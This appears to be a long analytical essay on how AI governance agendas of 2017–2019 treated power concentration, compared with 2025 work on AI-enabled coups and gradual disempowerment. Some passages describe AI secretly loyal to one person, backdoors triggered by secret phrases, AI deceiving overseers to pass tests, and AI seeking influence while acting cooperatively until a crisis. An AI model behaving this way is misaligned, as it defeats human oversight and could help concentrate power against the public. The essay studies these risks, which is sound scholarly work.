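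A simpler division can avoid this gap. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) considered only the two dangers in their title, but defined misuse broadly enough to include humans' catastrophic misuse of well-aligned AI. They argued that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase this danger. An AI system that reliably does what it is told is more useful to everyone, including a would-be dictator. Their remedies included good governance.

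Writers who name power concentration classify it differently. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists it under systemic risks, because fewer actors come to control AI capabilities. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments by optimists and pessimists about AI, groups it with human misuse. Seven speakers in that analysis describe a later stage of the same danger, arguing that a few organisations or states could use concentrated AI to monitor and control whole populations.

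More recent lists avoid the choice by giving power its own entry. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, separates "power centralization" from competition between developers or states, but its description of power centralization emphasises unequal benefits more than seizures of government.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) has a separate section on power, which includes cases where AI does exactly what its operators intend. It argues that concentrated power alone does not show that a catastrophe would follow, and that anyone who predicts one must also explain how influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. Explaining this would require studying both the people who might abuse power and the conditions that leave others unable to stop them.

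The older categories may have made this combined study less likely. Brundage and colleagues had set aside corporate and state control of AI, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe mentioned monopoly in only part of a sentence. The two works contain little about how lawfully acquired power could later become domination. The classification also helped determine the scope of a major research plan at Google DeepMind.

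But there are good reasons to doubt that the categories caused the neglect. In 2018, Dafoe had put robust totalitarianism first among his catastrophic risks without a category for it. Nuclear stability did not fit the division into accidents and misuse either, yet Zwetsloot and Dafoe described it as the area where analysts had explained structural concerns most clearly. A subject can get attention without a category if enough specialists already care about it.

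Some researchers had other reasons for avoiding the subject. When a commenter suggested reserving the term "misuse" for people who do "unsavory things" with AI that obeys them, Krueger partly agreed, but wanted to focus on human extinction. He wrote that the other topic "easily becomes too political, making coordination harder". Shah and colleagues excluded structural risks because they thought developers were poorly placed to address them. Neither gave the classification as a reason. The definitions do leave a gap between the categories, but the evidence that it kept anyone from studying power is weak.

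## What did other agendas of those years say about power and misuse?

Some other groups that wrote AI agendas between 2017 and 2019 paid more attention than the Oxford circle to power that companies and government agencies already had. The AI Now Institute at New York University did so most consistently. Other authors approached AI from law, applied ethics and American national security. The Asilomar principles, OpenAI's charter and Jesse Clifton's agenda on conflict between AI systems were the closest to Oxford in outlook.

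### Employers, police and landlords

Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research and Meredith Whittaker of Google led AI Now, which grew out of a symposium they chaired with the Obama White House in July 2016. In AI Now's second annual report, *AI Now 2017 Report*, Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues (2017) asked how AI systems might "centralize authority and power", much as Dafoe did a year later. They looked for answers in workplaces, police departments and courts.

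Software already helped employers decide whom to hire and dismiss, and workers often didn't know when it was tracking them. Campolo and colleagues worried that owners would gain power "under the guise of technical neutrality". A warehouse manager who had always negotiated the pace of work with staff, for instance, could let a program set it, then present the pace as a technical result and refuse to discuss it. Dafoe wrote mostly about workers losing their jobs to AI, rather than losing their say in jobs they keep.

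Campolo and colleagues' main historical example of state power was the Book of Life, a registry that IBM helped apartheid South Africa build to classify its population by race. The government used it between 1967 and 1983 to move people out of their homes and into segregated neighbourhoods. The system had constant technical problems, and the government eventually abandoned it. But Campolo and colleagues cited the historians Paul Edwards and Gabrielle Hecht, who argued that such a project can succeed politically even if it fails technically. The registry still established racial identity as a basis for governing people.

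Dafoe expected power to shift as lie detectors and emotion recognition became good enough to reveal what people intend. The AI Now Institute thought such tools could do damage even if they didn't work, which is a useful correction. *Let’s begin with better regulation, protecting workers*, which summarises the institute's 2018 recommendations, draws a comparison between phrenology and software that claims to read personality or mental health from faces, and warns against using such software in hiring, insurance, education and policing. An applicant whom the software wrongly labels dishonest still doesn't get the job. Dafoe's concern still applies, though, because a government has more reason to keep a registry that works well than one that breaks down.

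Campolo and colleagues also described harm that no one intended. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group had found that PredPol, a program that predicts where crimes will occur, would send more police to neighbourhoods of colour in Oakland, California. For example, two districts might each have 100 offences a month, of which past patrols recorded 60 in the first and 40 in the second. If the program sends every additional patrol to the first district, officers will record more crime there, and the new records will seem to justify the decision. Zwetsloot and Dafoe could have used this as an example of structural risk, but their examples came mostly from war and industry.

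AI Now's remedies changed over the three years. In 2017, Campolo and colleagues wanted agencies responsible for criminal justice, health, welfare and education to stop using "black box" systems, which outsiders cannot examine. *AI Now 2018 Report* (Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues, 2018) concentrated on who is responsible when AI harms people and how victims can obtain a remedy. According to *AI Report Recommends Stronger Ethical Safeguards*, a summary by the MacArthur Foundation, one of the institute's funders, that year's recommendations included oversight by regulators who know a particular sector, worker representation inside companies and protection for whistleblowers.

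By 2019 the institute relied much more on organised resistance. *AI Now 2019 Report* (Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues, 2019) described tenants who opposed face recognition in their buildings and students who protested against technology companies' contracts with military and border agencies. As Digital Watch noted in *AI Now Institute publishes 2019 report*, the report credited such groups, journalists and researchers with most of the pressure for limits on AI. Corporate ethics statements had done much less. AI Now also wanted regulators to ban face recognition in important decisions.

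Organised workers can put pressure on an employer because the employer needs their labour. A warehouse strike costs the employer little once machines move the boxes. AI Now's remedies are therefore better suited to AI that helps managers control workers than to AI that replaces them. The institute studied managers' use of AI to control workers because it was already happening, and in 2017 researchers expected few jobs to disappear entirely in the near term. But anyone who expected transformative AI would have needed to find another source of bargaining power for workers.

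### Law, ethics and national security

The American law professor Ryan Calo listed questions for governments in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2017). Boing Boing (2017) reported that he wrote for "policymakers, investors, technologists, scholars, and students". He divided the subject into five areas: justice and equity, the use of force, safety and certification, privacy, and taxation and the displacement of labour.

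Calo linked privacy to power. Software that finds patterns in large datasets can infer intimate facts about people who have disclosed only innocuous ones. He also worried about "data parity", because a few large companies hold the data that smaller firms and public-interest researchers would need to build or check AI systems. Dafoe described the same advantage as a cause of oligopoly. Calo suggested that governments acquire more expertise and remove legal obstacles to outside scrutiny, such as anti-hacking laws under which a researcher could be prosecuted for testing a company's system. He thought an AI apocalypse was too remote to deserve much attention from policymakers.

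Jess Whittlestone and colleagues in Cambridge wrote a roadmap for research on algorithms, data and AI, which the Nuffield Foundation published in 2019. They thought the many lists of ethical principles then in circulation were too vague to settle hard cases. For example, almost everyone supports both privacy and better public services, but a hospital training a diagnostic system on its patients' records may have to give up some of their privacy to improve its service. They identified four such tensions and recommended clarifying the concepts, gathering evidence and finding out what the public would accept.

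The roadmap treats power mostly as a question of who wins and who loses when a technology benefits one group at another's expense. This is a weakness in its method, which calls for a fair balance between values in tension. The result depends on who decides what is fair, and AI Now would have started with that question. If a hospital decides alone, for example, it will probably favor its own need for data.

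At Harvard's Belfer Center, Greg Allen and Taniel Chan wrote *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017) for the American intelligence community's research agency. They compared AI with nuclear weapons, aircraft, cyber-operations and biotechnology, and expected it to change military, informational and economic power. They warned that cheap drones might let weak states and terrorists carry out long-range precision strikes, which only major armies had been able to do, and that forged recordings might weaken trust in many institutions. The Malicious Use report contained similar warnings a few months later.

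Allen and Chan, however, treated one concentration of power as a goal. They wanted the United States to keep its technological lead, while also funding safety research and studying which uses of AI to restrict by treaty. A Pentagon official would see a large American lead as a form of security, but for almost anyone else, whether it provides security depends on how the United States uses it.

Their most original remark about domestic power was that automation might expose rich countries to something like the "resource curse", the tendency of states with large oil or mineral revenues to govern badly. A ruler who lives on oil money doesn't need a productive population to tax, so he has less reason to educate people or listen to them. Income from machines could have the same effect. Dafoe did not pursue this possibility in his agenda a year later.

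### Principles, a charter and a theory of conflict

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, held a conference at Asilomar. It then published 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 per cent of the participants who responded. Several concern power. Under these, developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, the prosperity that AI creates should reach everyone, and those who control highly advanced AI should respect the civic processes on which a healthy society depends. The last principle is that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity "rather than one state or organization".

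Requiring nine in ten people to agree favours statements that demand little of anyone. The Asilomar principles contain no procedure for deciding whether a company has subverted a civic process, or a penalty for doing so. But they show that concern about one organisation controlling superintelligence was common in this community by early 2017, before Dafoe drafted his agenda.

OpenAI responded to a similar concern with promises about its own conduct. When it started, OpenAI (2015) wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". In its Charter of April 2018, it promised to use any influence over AGI for everyone's benefit and to avoid enabling uses that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". It also promised that if another careful project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing and help. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even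 chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

The second promise resembles the mergers that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had recommended for AI races. Merging two projects into one increases the concentration of power that the first promise was meant to restrain. The Charter doesn't explain how to weigh the two promises, and the word "unduly" leaves OpenAI to judge how much concentration is too much.

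Within days OpenAI was also arguing for an American lead. On 18 April, Jack Clark (2018), an OpenAI employee who had co-written the Malicious Use report, gave Congress a copy of the Charter and recommendations meant to let the United States lead in AI and so coordinate the global response. His reasoning resembles Dafoe's on close races, in that a comfortable lead gives whoever holds it room to organise everyone else.

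Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is narrower and more theoretical. Clifton, of the Center on Long-Term Risk, wanted to prevent powerful AI systems from fighting or carrying out threats against one another, because such conflicts could cause enormous suffering. He drew on the political scientist James Fearon's account of why states go to war even though war is wasteful.

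Suppose two sides dispute something worth 1. The stronger side would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to the stronger side and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to the weaker. Both would do better with any settlement that gives the stronger side between 0.5 and 0.7. If the stronger side wrongly believes that it would win with probability 0.85, it will refuse anything below 0.75, which is more than the weaker side will concede.

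War can also start when both sides know the odds. If the stronger side's chance of winning will soon rise to 0.9, it will later demand at least 0.8. The weaker side would then get at most 0.2, less than the 0.3 it can expect from fighting now. The stronger side could prevent the war by promising not to exploit its future strength, but only if the weaker side could rely on that promise.

AI systems that can inspect each other's code might make such promises credible. The same ability would make threats credible too, which is why Clifton wanted research on how to build systems that bargain peacefully and resist extortion. He had less reason to examine who owns the systems. In a model of this kind, a settlement between two dictators' AI systems counts as a success, regardless of how it affects the people the dictators rule.

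### How the agendas compare

The table includes the two main Oxford documents for comparison. Some texts don't name a wrongdoer, so the third column lists the people or organisations whose conduct most worried the authors.

| Agenda | Time horizon | Main wrongdoer | Mechanism of harm | Remedy | Intended reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Now Institute, 2017–2019 | Present and near future | Employers, public agencies, technology companies | Monitoring and scoring of people who cannot object | Audits, bans, regulation, organised workers | Policymakers, advocates, researchers |
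| Calo, 2017 | Present and near future | Companies and governments with the most data | Inference of private facts, decisions nobody can check | Expertise in government, freer outside scrutiny | Policymakers, investors, technologists, scholars, students |
| Whittlestone and colleagues, 2019 | Present and near future | None in particular | Conflicts between values that vague principles hide | Clearer concepts, evidence, public involvement | Researchers and their funders |
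| Allen and Chan, 2017 | Present to several decades | Rival states, terrorists | Cheap weapons, forgery, automated hacking | American lead, safety research, treaties | American security officials |
| Asilomar principles, 2017 | Present to superintelligence | Careless developers, a state or organisation seeking control | Races, subversion of civic processes | Shared norms | AI researchers and companies |
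| OpenAI, 2018 | Until AGI | Racing developers, users who seek excessive power | Neglect of safety, concentrated control | Promises about its own conduct | Its staff and the public |
| Clifton, 2019 | Transformative AI | AI systems that threaten or fight | Failed bargaining | AI designed to make safe commitments | Researchers |
| Dafoe, 2018 | Transformative AI | Rival states, repressive rulers | Races, surveillance, force without soldiers | National and global institutions | Scholars, policymakers, philanthropists |
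| Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | Five years | Criminals, terrorists, repressive governments | Cheaper and better-targeted attacks | Security practices, caution in publishing | Policymakers, AI researchers |

### Power already held and power still to come

AI Now studied power that named companies and agencies already held, so its researchers could interview a driver whom an app had dismissed or read the contract between a police force and its supplier. The Oxford researchers studied power that future systems might confer, and Dafoe had to rely on history, formal models and experts' guesses because the systems that worried him most did not exist yet.

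Researchers who spend their time on abuses by Amazon or a border agency are also unlikely to trust a similar organisation with more power in an emergency. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn could consider giving "some actor" a decisive advantage partly because they did not specify who the actor was. If they had asked about a particular ministry or company, they would have had to discuss how it had used its existing power.

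AI Now's method has the opposite weakness, because a study of documented abuses will miss a danger that has no precedent. No government in 2017 could have replaced its army with machines, so there were no cases to study. Dafoe had to work out in advance what would follow if governments no longer depended on soldiers who could refuse orders.

The two agendas differ in emphasis. Campolo and colleagues mentioned autonomous weapons and geopolitical power, Dafoe discussed office cameras and monopolies, and both feared that governments would use AI against their own citizens. But Dafoe was mainly concerned with whether democratic institutions would survive, whereas Campolo and colleagues showed that people can suffer this kind of control within a democracy. Their American example was a registry of non-citizens from 25 countries, nearly all predominantly Muslim, which the government set up after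 the attacks of September 2001. Officials dismantled it in the last days of the Obama administration but kept the data.

### The dispute over near-term and long-term concerns

By 2019 many researchers described these differences as a split between "near-term" and "long-term" concerns, and each side objected to the other. Calo argued that attention to an AI apocalypse could distract policymakers from existing harms. Crawford had suggested in the *New York Times* in 2016 that rich white men might fear a superior artificial predator because they had little else to fear from AI, and that AI was already harming people who faced discrimination.

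Researchers focused on long-term risks usually answered the charge of distraction by arguing that these risks were larger and more neglected. A biased bail program does serious harm, but a court can withdraw it, while nobody can reverse extinction or a permanent dictatorship. Dafoe added that extreme dangers may need attention long before they arrive. These arguments answer the charge only if near-term and long-term research don't compete for the same money and political attention, and neither side had measured whether they did.

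In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called it a mistake to separate the two sets of concerns. Cave had worked on the Nuffield roadmap and Ó hÉigeartaigh on the Malicious Use report. They argued that current problems can grow into future ones, and that the rules and institutions built for current AI will influence how people handle more powerful systems. For instance, a regulator that learns to inspect welfare software will have staff and legal powers that it may later need for those systems.

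Carina Prunkl and Whittlestone went further in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), arguing that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" conflate four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how long its effects last, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. A researcher can care about the distant effects of existing technology or the immediate effects of future technology.

Prunkl and Whittlestone's four questions help explain why domestic repression was hard to classify. A government can build a surveillance state with existing AI, which makes the subject look near-term, but the regime might last for generations and harm millions of people. Dafoe had treated repression as both a near-term challenge and a catastrophic risk. Someone using the four questions would not have to choose between those categories.

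Clearer labels could not resolve every disagreement, because some of the remedies conflict. AI Now wanted companies to give up the trade secrecy that prevented scrutiny of systems in public use, while Bostrom worried that publishing algorithms would make the race to superintelligence closer. That conflict is small in practice, since inspecting a bail program won't help anyone build a superintelligence. A conflict over the number of developers is harder to avoid, because people who fear corporate power may want more and smaller developers, while people who fear a race may want fewer.

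### The Charter's clause in 2026

OpenAI faced the same choice about its own size. Lawfare reported that when OpenAI created a profit-making subsidiary in 2019, the operating agreement put the Charter's principles ahead of any obligation to make a profit. In October 2025 OpenAI finished reorganising into a foundation and a public benefit corporation, a business that must consider interests beyond its shareholders'. The foundation owned about a quarter of the business, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* (2026), and the board would decide how to weigh these interests. Not For Private Gain's *November update* shows that critics had listed the promise to stop competing among the protections at stake.

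OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), published a new set of five principles in *Our principles* on 26 April 2026. He wrote that either a handful of companies would control superintelligence or people would hold power in a decentralised way, and that OpenAI would resist the technology's potential to "consolidate power in the hands of the few". He also wanted democratic processes, not only AI companies, to settle the key decisions. The aim of the 2018 clause therefore remained, still under the first principle.

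Altman's principles did not include the promise to stop and assist a rival. Instead, he expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious problems before going further. He did not say what would trigger such a period, and nothing in this expectation obliges OpenAI to give up its own project. He also promised to be open about when and why the principles change, but did not mention the Charter or say whether its commitments still applied. The Charter, including both promises, was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026.

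Altman's main remedy for concentrated power was to give as many people as possible access to capable AI. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* pointed out that he did not propose a variety of competing providers as an alternative, so OpenAI could remain a central supplier while presenting itself as a force for decentralisation. Access lets people do things like draft a legal complaint they could not have afforded, but the supplier can still change the system, raise the price or cut them off. AI Now had wanted people to have some power over the companies as well as the use of their products.

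OpenAI later gave competition a larger role. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Altman and his co-authors wrote that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". They also proposed shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, partly so that cautious companies would not fall behind, as Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) explained. In 2018 OpenAI had offered to leave a dangerous race. It now proposed that all competitors stay in and accept the same rules, which would leave power less concentrated but would require all of them to agree.

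## How far did they anticipate today's concern with power concentration?

The agendas of 2017–2019 contain most of the ideas behind today's concern with power concentration, but they seldom connect them. Dafoe saw that rulers might no longer need soldiers and that workers might earn a shrinking share of national income. He did not describe a company executive who secretly makes AI systems loyal to himself, or ask whether governments would keep serving people they no longer needed. Other writers developed both ideas in 2025, the first as a sudden seizure of power and the second as a slow loss of influence.

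### How AI could help someone seize a state

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argued that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. They considered AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, and thought it could plausibly exist within five or ten years. They worried most about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies.

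Davidson and colleagues used the term "singularly loyal" for AI systems that obey only one leader. Their argument starts from the fact that even dictators depend on other people. They need soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these people may refuse. A leader who replaces them with singularly loyal AI systems no longer has to win their support.

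The danger can arise before anyone plans a coup. In one scenario, an army under threat from a rival state hurriedly replaces soldiers with robots. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but don't specify what to do when the two conflict. The robots will therefore follow some illegal orders, which may be enough to make a coup possible.

Training AI to put the law first would help, but in a constitutional crisis two authorities may each claim that the law is on their side. An AI system may also depend on the people giving it orders to tell it about recent events, and they can lie. Davidson and colleagues considered letting a committee settle unclear cases, but pointed out that if every AI system deferred to the committee, the committee could stage a coup itself.

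A leader could also make an AI system secretly loyal, so that it appeared to serve everyone while working for one person. Davidson and colleagues thought the head of an AI company would be best placed to do this, especially after replacing the company's engineers with AI. He could order those AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal, and that generation could do the same to its successors. Eventually the army might buy weapons controlled by these later systems, and only the executive would know whom they served.

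This plan needs far better AI than existed in 2025. Davidson and colleagues accepted that the deceptions researchers could train into AI at the time were basic and easy to discover, and that detection would improve too. They feared that a company far ahead of everyone else would have more capable AI than its auditors, or would not show the auditors enough of its training data.

A company with a large enough lead might not need to corrupt the army's systems. In one scenario, an AI company automates its research, replaces all its employees and builds factories full of general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make thousands of tiny drones, uses them against key officials and declares himself head of state. A president with exclusive access to the best AI might take a more conventional route, winning landslides with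 carefully targeted messages, prosecuting selected opponents and staging an attack that seems to come from abroad, until he can safely dissolve the legislature.

Davidson and colleagues supported these scenarios with an estimate of how much work one company's AI could do. By 2030 the largest AI company might have computers capable of about 10²³ calculations a second, while estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computing power as efficiently as the brain, the company could run between a million and ten billion copies at once. Each copy could work 8,760 hours a year, almost five times as long as an average American employee. The company would have the equivalent of 5 million to 50 billion workers, compared with about 20 million full-time researchers worldwide.

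The top of this range would give one company an overwhelming advantage. At the bottom, the company would have a quarter as many researchers as the rest of the world. That would matter a great deal if all its researchers designed weapons, but a large government might hope to keep up. Davidson and colleagues considered the upper end more plausible, partly because AI would help make itself more efficient.

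Davidson and colleagues also listed many remedies. AI developers could train their systems to refuse to help with coups, and let independent auditors look for secret loyalties. Armies could buy AI from several suppliers and make sure that no individual commands enough of it to overthrow the government. More tentatively, they suggested barring fully autonomous weapons from firing on citizens at home, and fitting the weapons with a remote off-switch under human control. They advised against merging AI development into one national project unless this was necessary to reduce other risks, whereas some of the Oxford researchers had been more willing to consider a single authority.

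Their case is weakest on how likely a coup attempt is. They called the risk "alarmingly high" but made no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power in this way. They reasoned that many would try only if they had an easy opportunity, so removing the opportunities could prevent most attempts. That is a good reason to take precautions, especially those that require little effort, but it does not establish how probable a coup is. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, which shows that the ambition to seize power is common enough, but coups have been rare in stable democracies.

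### How people could lose influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose power without anyone seizing it. States and markets serve people partly because they depend on them. Employers pay workers because they need the work, and governments have reason to educate and listen to people who supply taxes and soldiers. If AI can meet these needs better and more cheaply, the incentive to look after people weakens, even if nobody wishes them harm.

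A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages loses money when workers fall ill or go on strike, so it has a reason to build hospitals and to negotiate. If AI companies later paid most of the taxes, a strike would cost the government little, while a company could threaten to ruin its budget by moving abroad. Workers would still have the vote, but they would have lost one way of making the government respect it.

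Kulveit and colleagues argued that this process could eventually cause an existential catastrophe without any single transformative advance in AI, and that current trends and incentives might be enough. They therefore thought that people would have to not only prevent AI systems from pursuing hostile goals but also keep influence over the economy, culture and the state as these came to depend on AI. This would take international coordination, regulation and research that nobody had yet done.

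Another classification of catastrophic risks, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), reduced the scenario to a chain of events in which AI becomes widely used, displaces people from paid work, and leaves them unable to afford what they need to survive. It describes the risk as unintentional and spread across many agents, with no single defining event, which is very close to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe meant by structural risk.

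A basic income would break the chain by keeping people fed, but people living on it would have no labour to withdraw and would depend on the continued goodwill of whoever pays them. The Oxford proposals for sharing AI's wealth have the same weakness, because they did more to distribute money than power.

The two dangers can reinforce each other. Davidson and colleagues pointed out that a government funded by taxes on AI projects would have less economic reason to make its citizens prosper, and that the citizens would then be less able to resist a coup. After a coup, the new ruler could use AI to replace striking workers, as well as the allies whom an ordinary dictator has to keep satisfied.

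### A new priority and its critics

Davidson and colleagues wanted everyone who cares about democracy and freedom to treat preventing such coups as a "top priority". 80,000 Hours, a careers advice non-profit, published a profile of extreme power concentration as a problem to work on. In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, whom Dafoe had especially thanked in 2018, treated using AI to seize power as a major class of risk, separate from using it for destruction. He included AI companies, including the one he runs, among those that might seize power.

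*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios in which people gradually lose influence, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption in the meantime. AI companies need chips, electricity, customers and working courts. If mass unemployment led to riots or left too few people able to buy things, investment in AI might collapse before people had lost much power.

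This objection is stronger against a slow decline than against a coup, which might take only days once the systems are in place. It is also weaker if governments pay for AI. A state that fears its rivals might keep buying AI for its army through a depression, as states have bought weapons in past hard times.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a broader case for doubt in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expected AI to take decades to spread through the economy because organisations adopt new technology slowly even when it works well, which would give legislatures and courts much more time to respond. They also warned that policies meant to keep advanced AI in a few trusted hands could themselves concentrate power.

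Davidson and colleagues partly anticipated the point about adoption. They expected full automation to take time, but thought competition would push armies and AI companies to automate early. If they are right, slow adoption by hospitals and law firms gives little protection against a coup, though it gives much more against gradual disempowerment, which depends on what happens across the whole economy.

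### The claims side by side

The table compares the main claims made in 2025 with the closest passages from 2017–2019. "Stated" means an earlier text makes the claim and gives the main reason for it. "Partly stated" means it gives only the claim or only the reason, or describes a different culprit or consequence.

| Claim of 2025 | Earlier treatment | Nearest passage of 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders can use force without soldiers who might refuse | Stated | Dafoe: autonomous weapons remove the need for officers' consent |
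| Leaders can replace other people who might refuse | Partly stated | Bostrom and colleagues: automated security lets a regime survive without wider elites or the public |
| Democracies are also at risk | Stated | Dafoe: power shifts from publics to leaders, exposing democracies to backsliding and capture |
| Rivalry leads to hasty use of AI | Stated | Dafoe: competitors trade away safety, accountability and democracy |
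| AI can be secretly loyal to one person | Partly stated | Brundage and colleagues: a provider may hide a backdoor in its AI |
| A few people can keep the best AI for themselves | Partly stated | Dafoe: a leading team may close off its research to keep its lead |
| The head of a company can take over a state | Partly stated | Bostrom and colleagues: one organisation or individual may come to control everything |
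| An attacker can take over military AI | Partly stated | Brundage and colleagues: attackers make weapons fire on their own side |
| Leaders should agree on limits before they know who will win | Stated | Bostrom and colleagues: uncertainty gives everyone a reason to guarantee others some power |
| AI reduces the value of human labour | Stated | Dafoe: labour's share of income keeps shrinking |
| Governments neglect people whose taxes they don't need | Partly stated | Allen and Chan: automation may bring something like the "resource curse" |
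| Competition erodes human values even without misaligned AI | Stated | Dafoe: value erosion could follow even if the world avoids the other catastrophes |
| People lose influence without any single breakthrough | Partly stated | Dafoe: small improvements in AI could add up to a new world order |
| AI displaces people in culture | Absent | None, though several texts discuss persuasion |
| Losses in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another | Absent | None |

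The closest match is the argument that autonomous weapons could remove the check that soldiers place on leaders. Dafoe made it in 2018, describing the consent of officers and other military personnel as a historical check on leaders. Davidson and colleagues made it in 2025, calling people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders "a crucial check on power". But Dafoe had in mind a dictator who wants to repress people, whereas Davidson and colleagues explained how an elected leader could acquire an obedient army. They also extended the argument to tax officials, electoral commissions and anyone else whose cooperation a ruler needs.

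Dafoe's account of job losses closely matches today's concern, but his view of their political effects differs. In a footnote, he wrote that AI could displace enough workers to cause a crisis on the scale of the Great Depression, even without especially novel abilities. He quoted the economist Larry Summers, who suspected that a third of American men aged 25 to 54 might be out of work by mid-century. Dafoe assumed that governments would have to reckon with the demands of displaced workers, whereas Kulveit and colleagues feared that governments might no longer have to.

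Dafoe also came near today's concern with power concentration when he compared AI safety to the problem of making capitalism serve the public. He argued that companies pursuing profit can do great harm, citing Enron's accounting fraud, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and Volkswagen's emissions fraud. These happened even though the companies employed informed people with common sense, and he warned that powerful AI might lack even common sense.

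Dafoe made this comparison to explain how an AI system could go wrong, but it also explains how a company could go wrong by using AI. If employees' common sense sometimes restrains a company, replacing the employees with AI removes that restraint, even if each AI system does exactly what the company wants. Dafoe did not draw this conclusion, which would have put a large part of the case for gradual disempowerment in his section on technical safety.

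He anticipated that case most clearly in his discussion of value erosion, which he thought competition could cause even in a world that had avoided misaligned AI. But he did not say that people would lose influence because AI had made them unnecessary, which is the central mechanism in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

### The missing executive

Dafoe's agenda never uses the words "coup", "usurp" or "loyalty", but that alone proves little, since "totalitarian capture" could include a coup. Dafoe also wanted institutions to resist "hijacking", and he wrote at the start of his chapter on politics that "new powerful actors may emerge". Any of these phrases could be stretched to cover the leader of an AI company.

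The rest of the agenda makes that reading unlikely. In his opening scenario, a laboratory is close to a breakthrough, and he asks what advice researchers can give it, but not what its director might do with superhuman abilities. In his discussion of companies and states, the government is always the stronger party, and he does not consider that a company might take control of it.

Dafoe came closer to today's concern when he asked in his overview how much it matters to the world whether the leader in AI is governed in a particular way, "e.g. transparently, by scientists". Pursuing this question might have revealed the danger of a chief executive who answers to nobody. But Dafoe raised it in the middle of a passage on international races and did not return to it at any length.

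Secret loyalties have a similar history. Dafoe warned that an advanced AI system might understand its overseers well enough to deceive them and pass their tests, in pursuit of goals that nobody had intended to give it. Davidson and colleagues described much the same deception, except that a person had deliberately built it into the system. They noted its resemblance to what safety researchers call deceptive alignment.

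Brundage and colleagues imagined a backdoor in a dishonest provider's AI, which is a precursor to today's concern with secretly loyal AI, so that concern was not entirely absent from the literature. But a backdoor usually changes what a system does only in a few rare situations, such as when someone enters a secret phrase, while a secretly loyal system would use its own judgement to help its master wherever it could. Brundage and colleagues were also thinking mainly of criminals and careless customers, and did not connect the backdoor to a seizure of government.

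Dafoe listed some of the later remedies. He suggested that the nature of the safety problem might call for protecting whistleblowers, giving AI scientists a voice in decisions, technically verifying some properties of AI systems and openly negotiating the systems' goals. Davidson and colleagues recommended versions of all four, but for a different purpose. Dafoe was concerned with systems that might be unsafe, whereas in Davidson and colleagues' account a whistleblower might report a chief executive who is preparing a coup. The same measures can serve both purposes, but a confidential channel that leads to the chief executive can help only with unsafe systems, not with a coup by that executive.

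The Oxford researchers Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn had warned that a private actor might seize power, and the people who agreed on the Asilomar principles had similar fears. Their texts do not explain how someone would do this, so it is hard to know which safeguards a company or a parliament should adopt.

### A precursor from technical safety

Paul Christiano, a technical safety researcher at OpenAI, came closer than Dafoe to describing a gradual loss of control. He published *What failure looks like* in March 2019, a month after Zwetsloot and Dafoe's essay. In it, he doubted that an AI catastrophe would follow the familiar story of a single superintelligence suddenly taking over. Dafoe had already cited him as a sceptic about sudden, localised progress in AI.

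Christiano began with the difficulty of measuring what people care about. AI can learn to reduce reported crimes more easily than to make people safer, because a computer can count the reports. As AI runs more of society, institutions may become extremely good at improving such figures while life gets worse. People may notice that something is wrong, but by then they may not understand the systems well enough to correct them, and many groups will be profiting from the way things are.

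He then described a more abrupt ending, in which training might produce AI systems that seek influence because influence helps them do well in training. These systems could behave well while people are able to correct them, then stop cooperating during a crisis such as a war or a natural disaster, when many automated systems fail together.

The slow part of Christiano's scenario resembles *Gradual Disempowerment* in that both are gradual and have no villain, but in his account people lose control because they cannot get AI to pursue what they really want. Kulveit and colleagues argued that people could lose influence even if nobody built an AI system with hostile goals, because institutions would need people less. Christiano was therefore describing an alignment failure, though one that spreads through companies and governments and would be hard to blame on any particular machine.

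His post also limits how much credit the governance agendas deserve. It appeared on a forum for AI safety researchers by the spring of 2019, and it gave a better, more detailed account of slow human decline than Dafoe's agenda did. Neither he nor Dafoe described a coup in similar detail.

### Could the matches be luck?

A long enough list of dangers will include something that resembles almost any later concern. If an agenda raises 200 issues, and each has a 1 per cent chance of matching a concern people have seven years later, the chance of at least one match is about 87 per cent, even if the author has no foresight. Dafoe warned that his agenda could feel like a "firehose" of questions and ideas.

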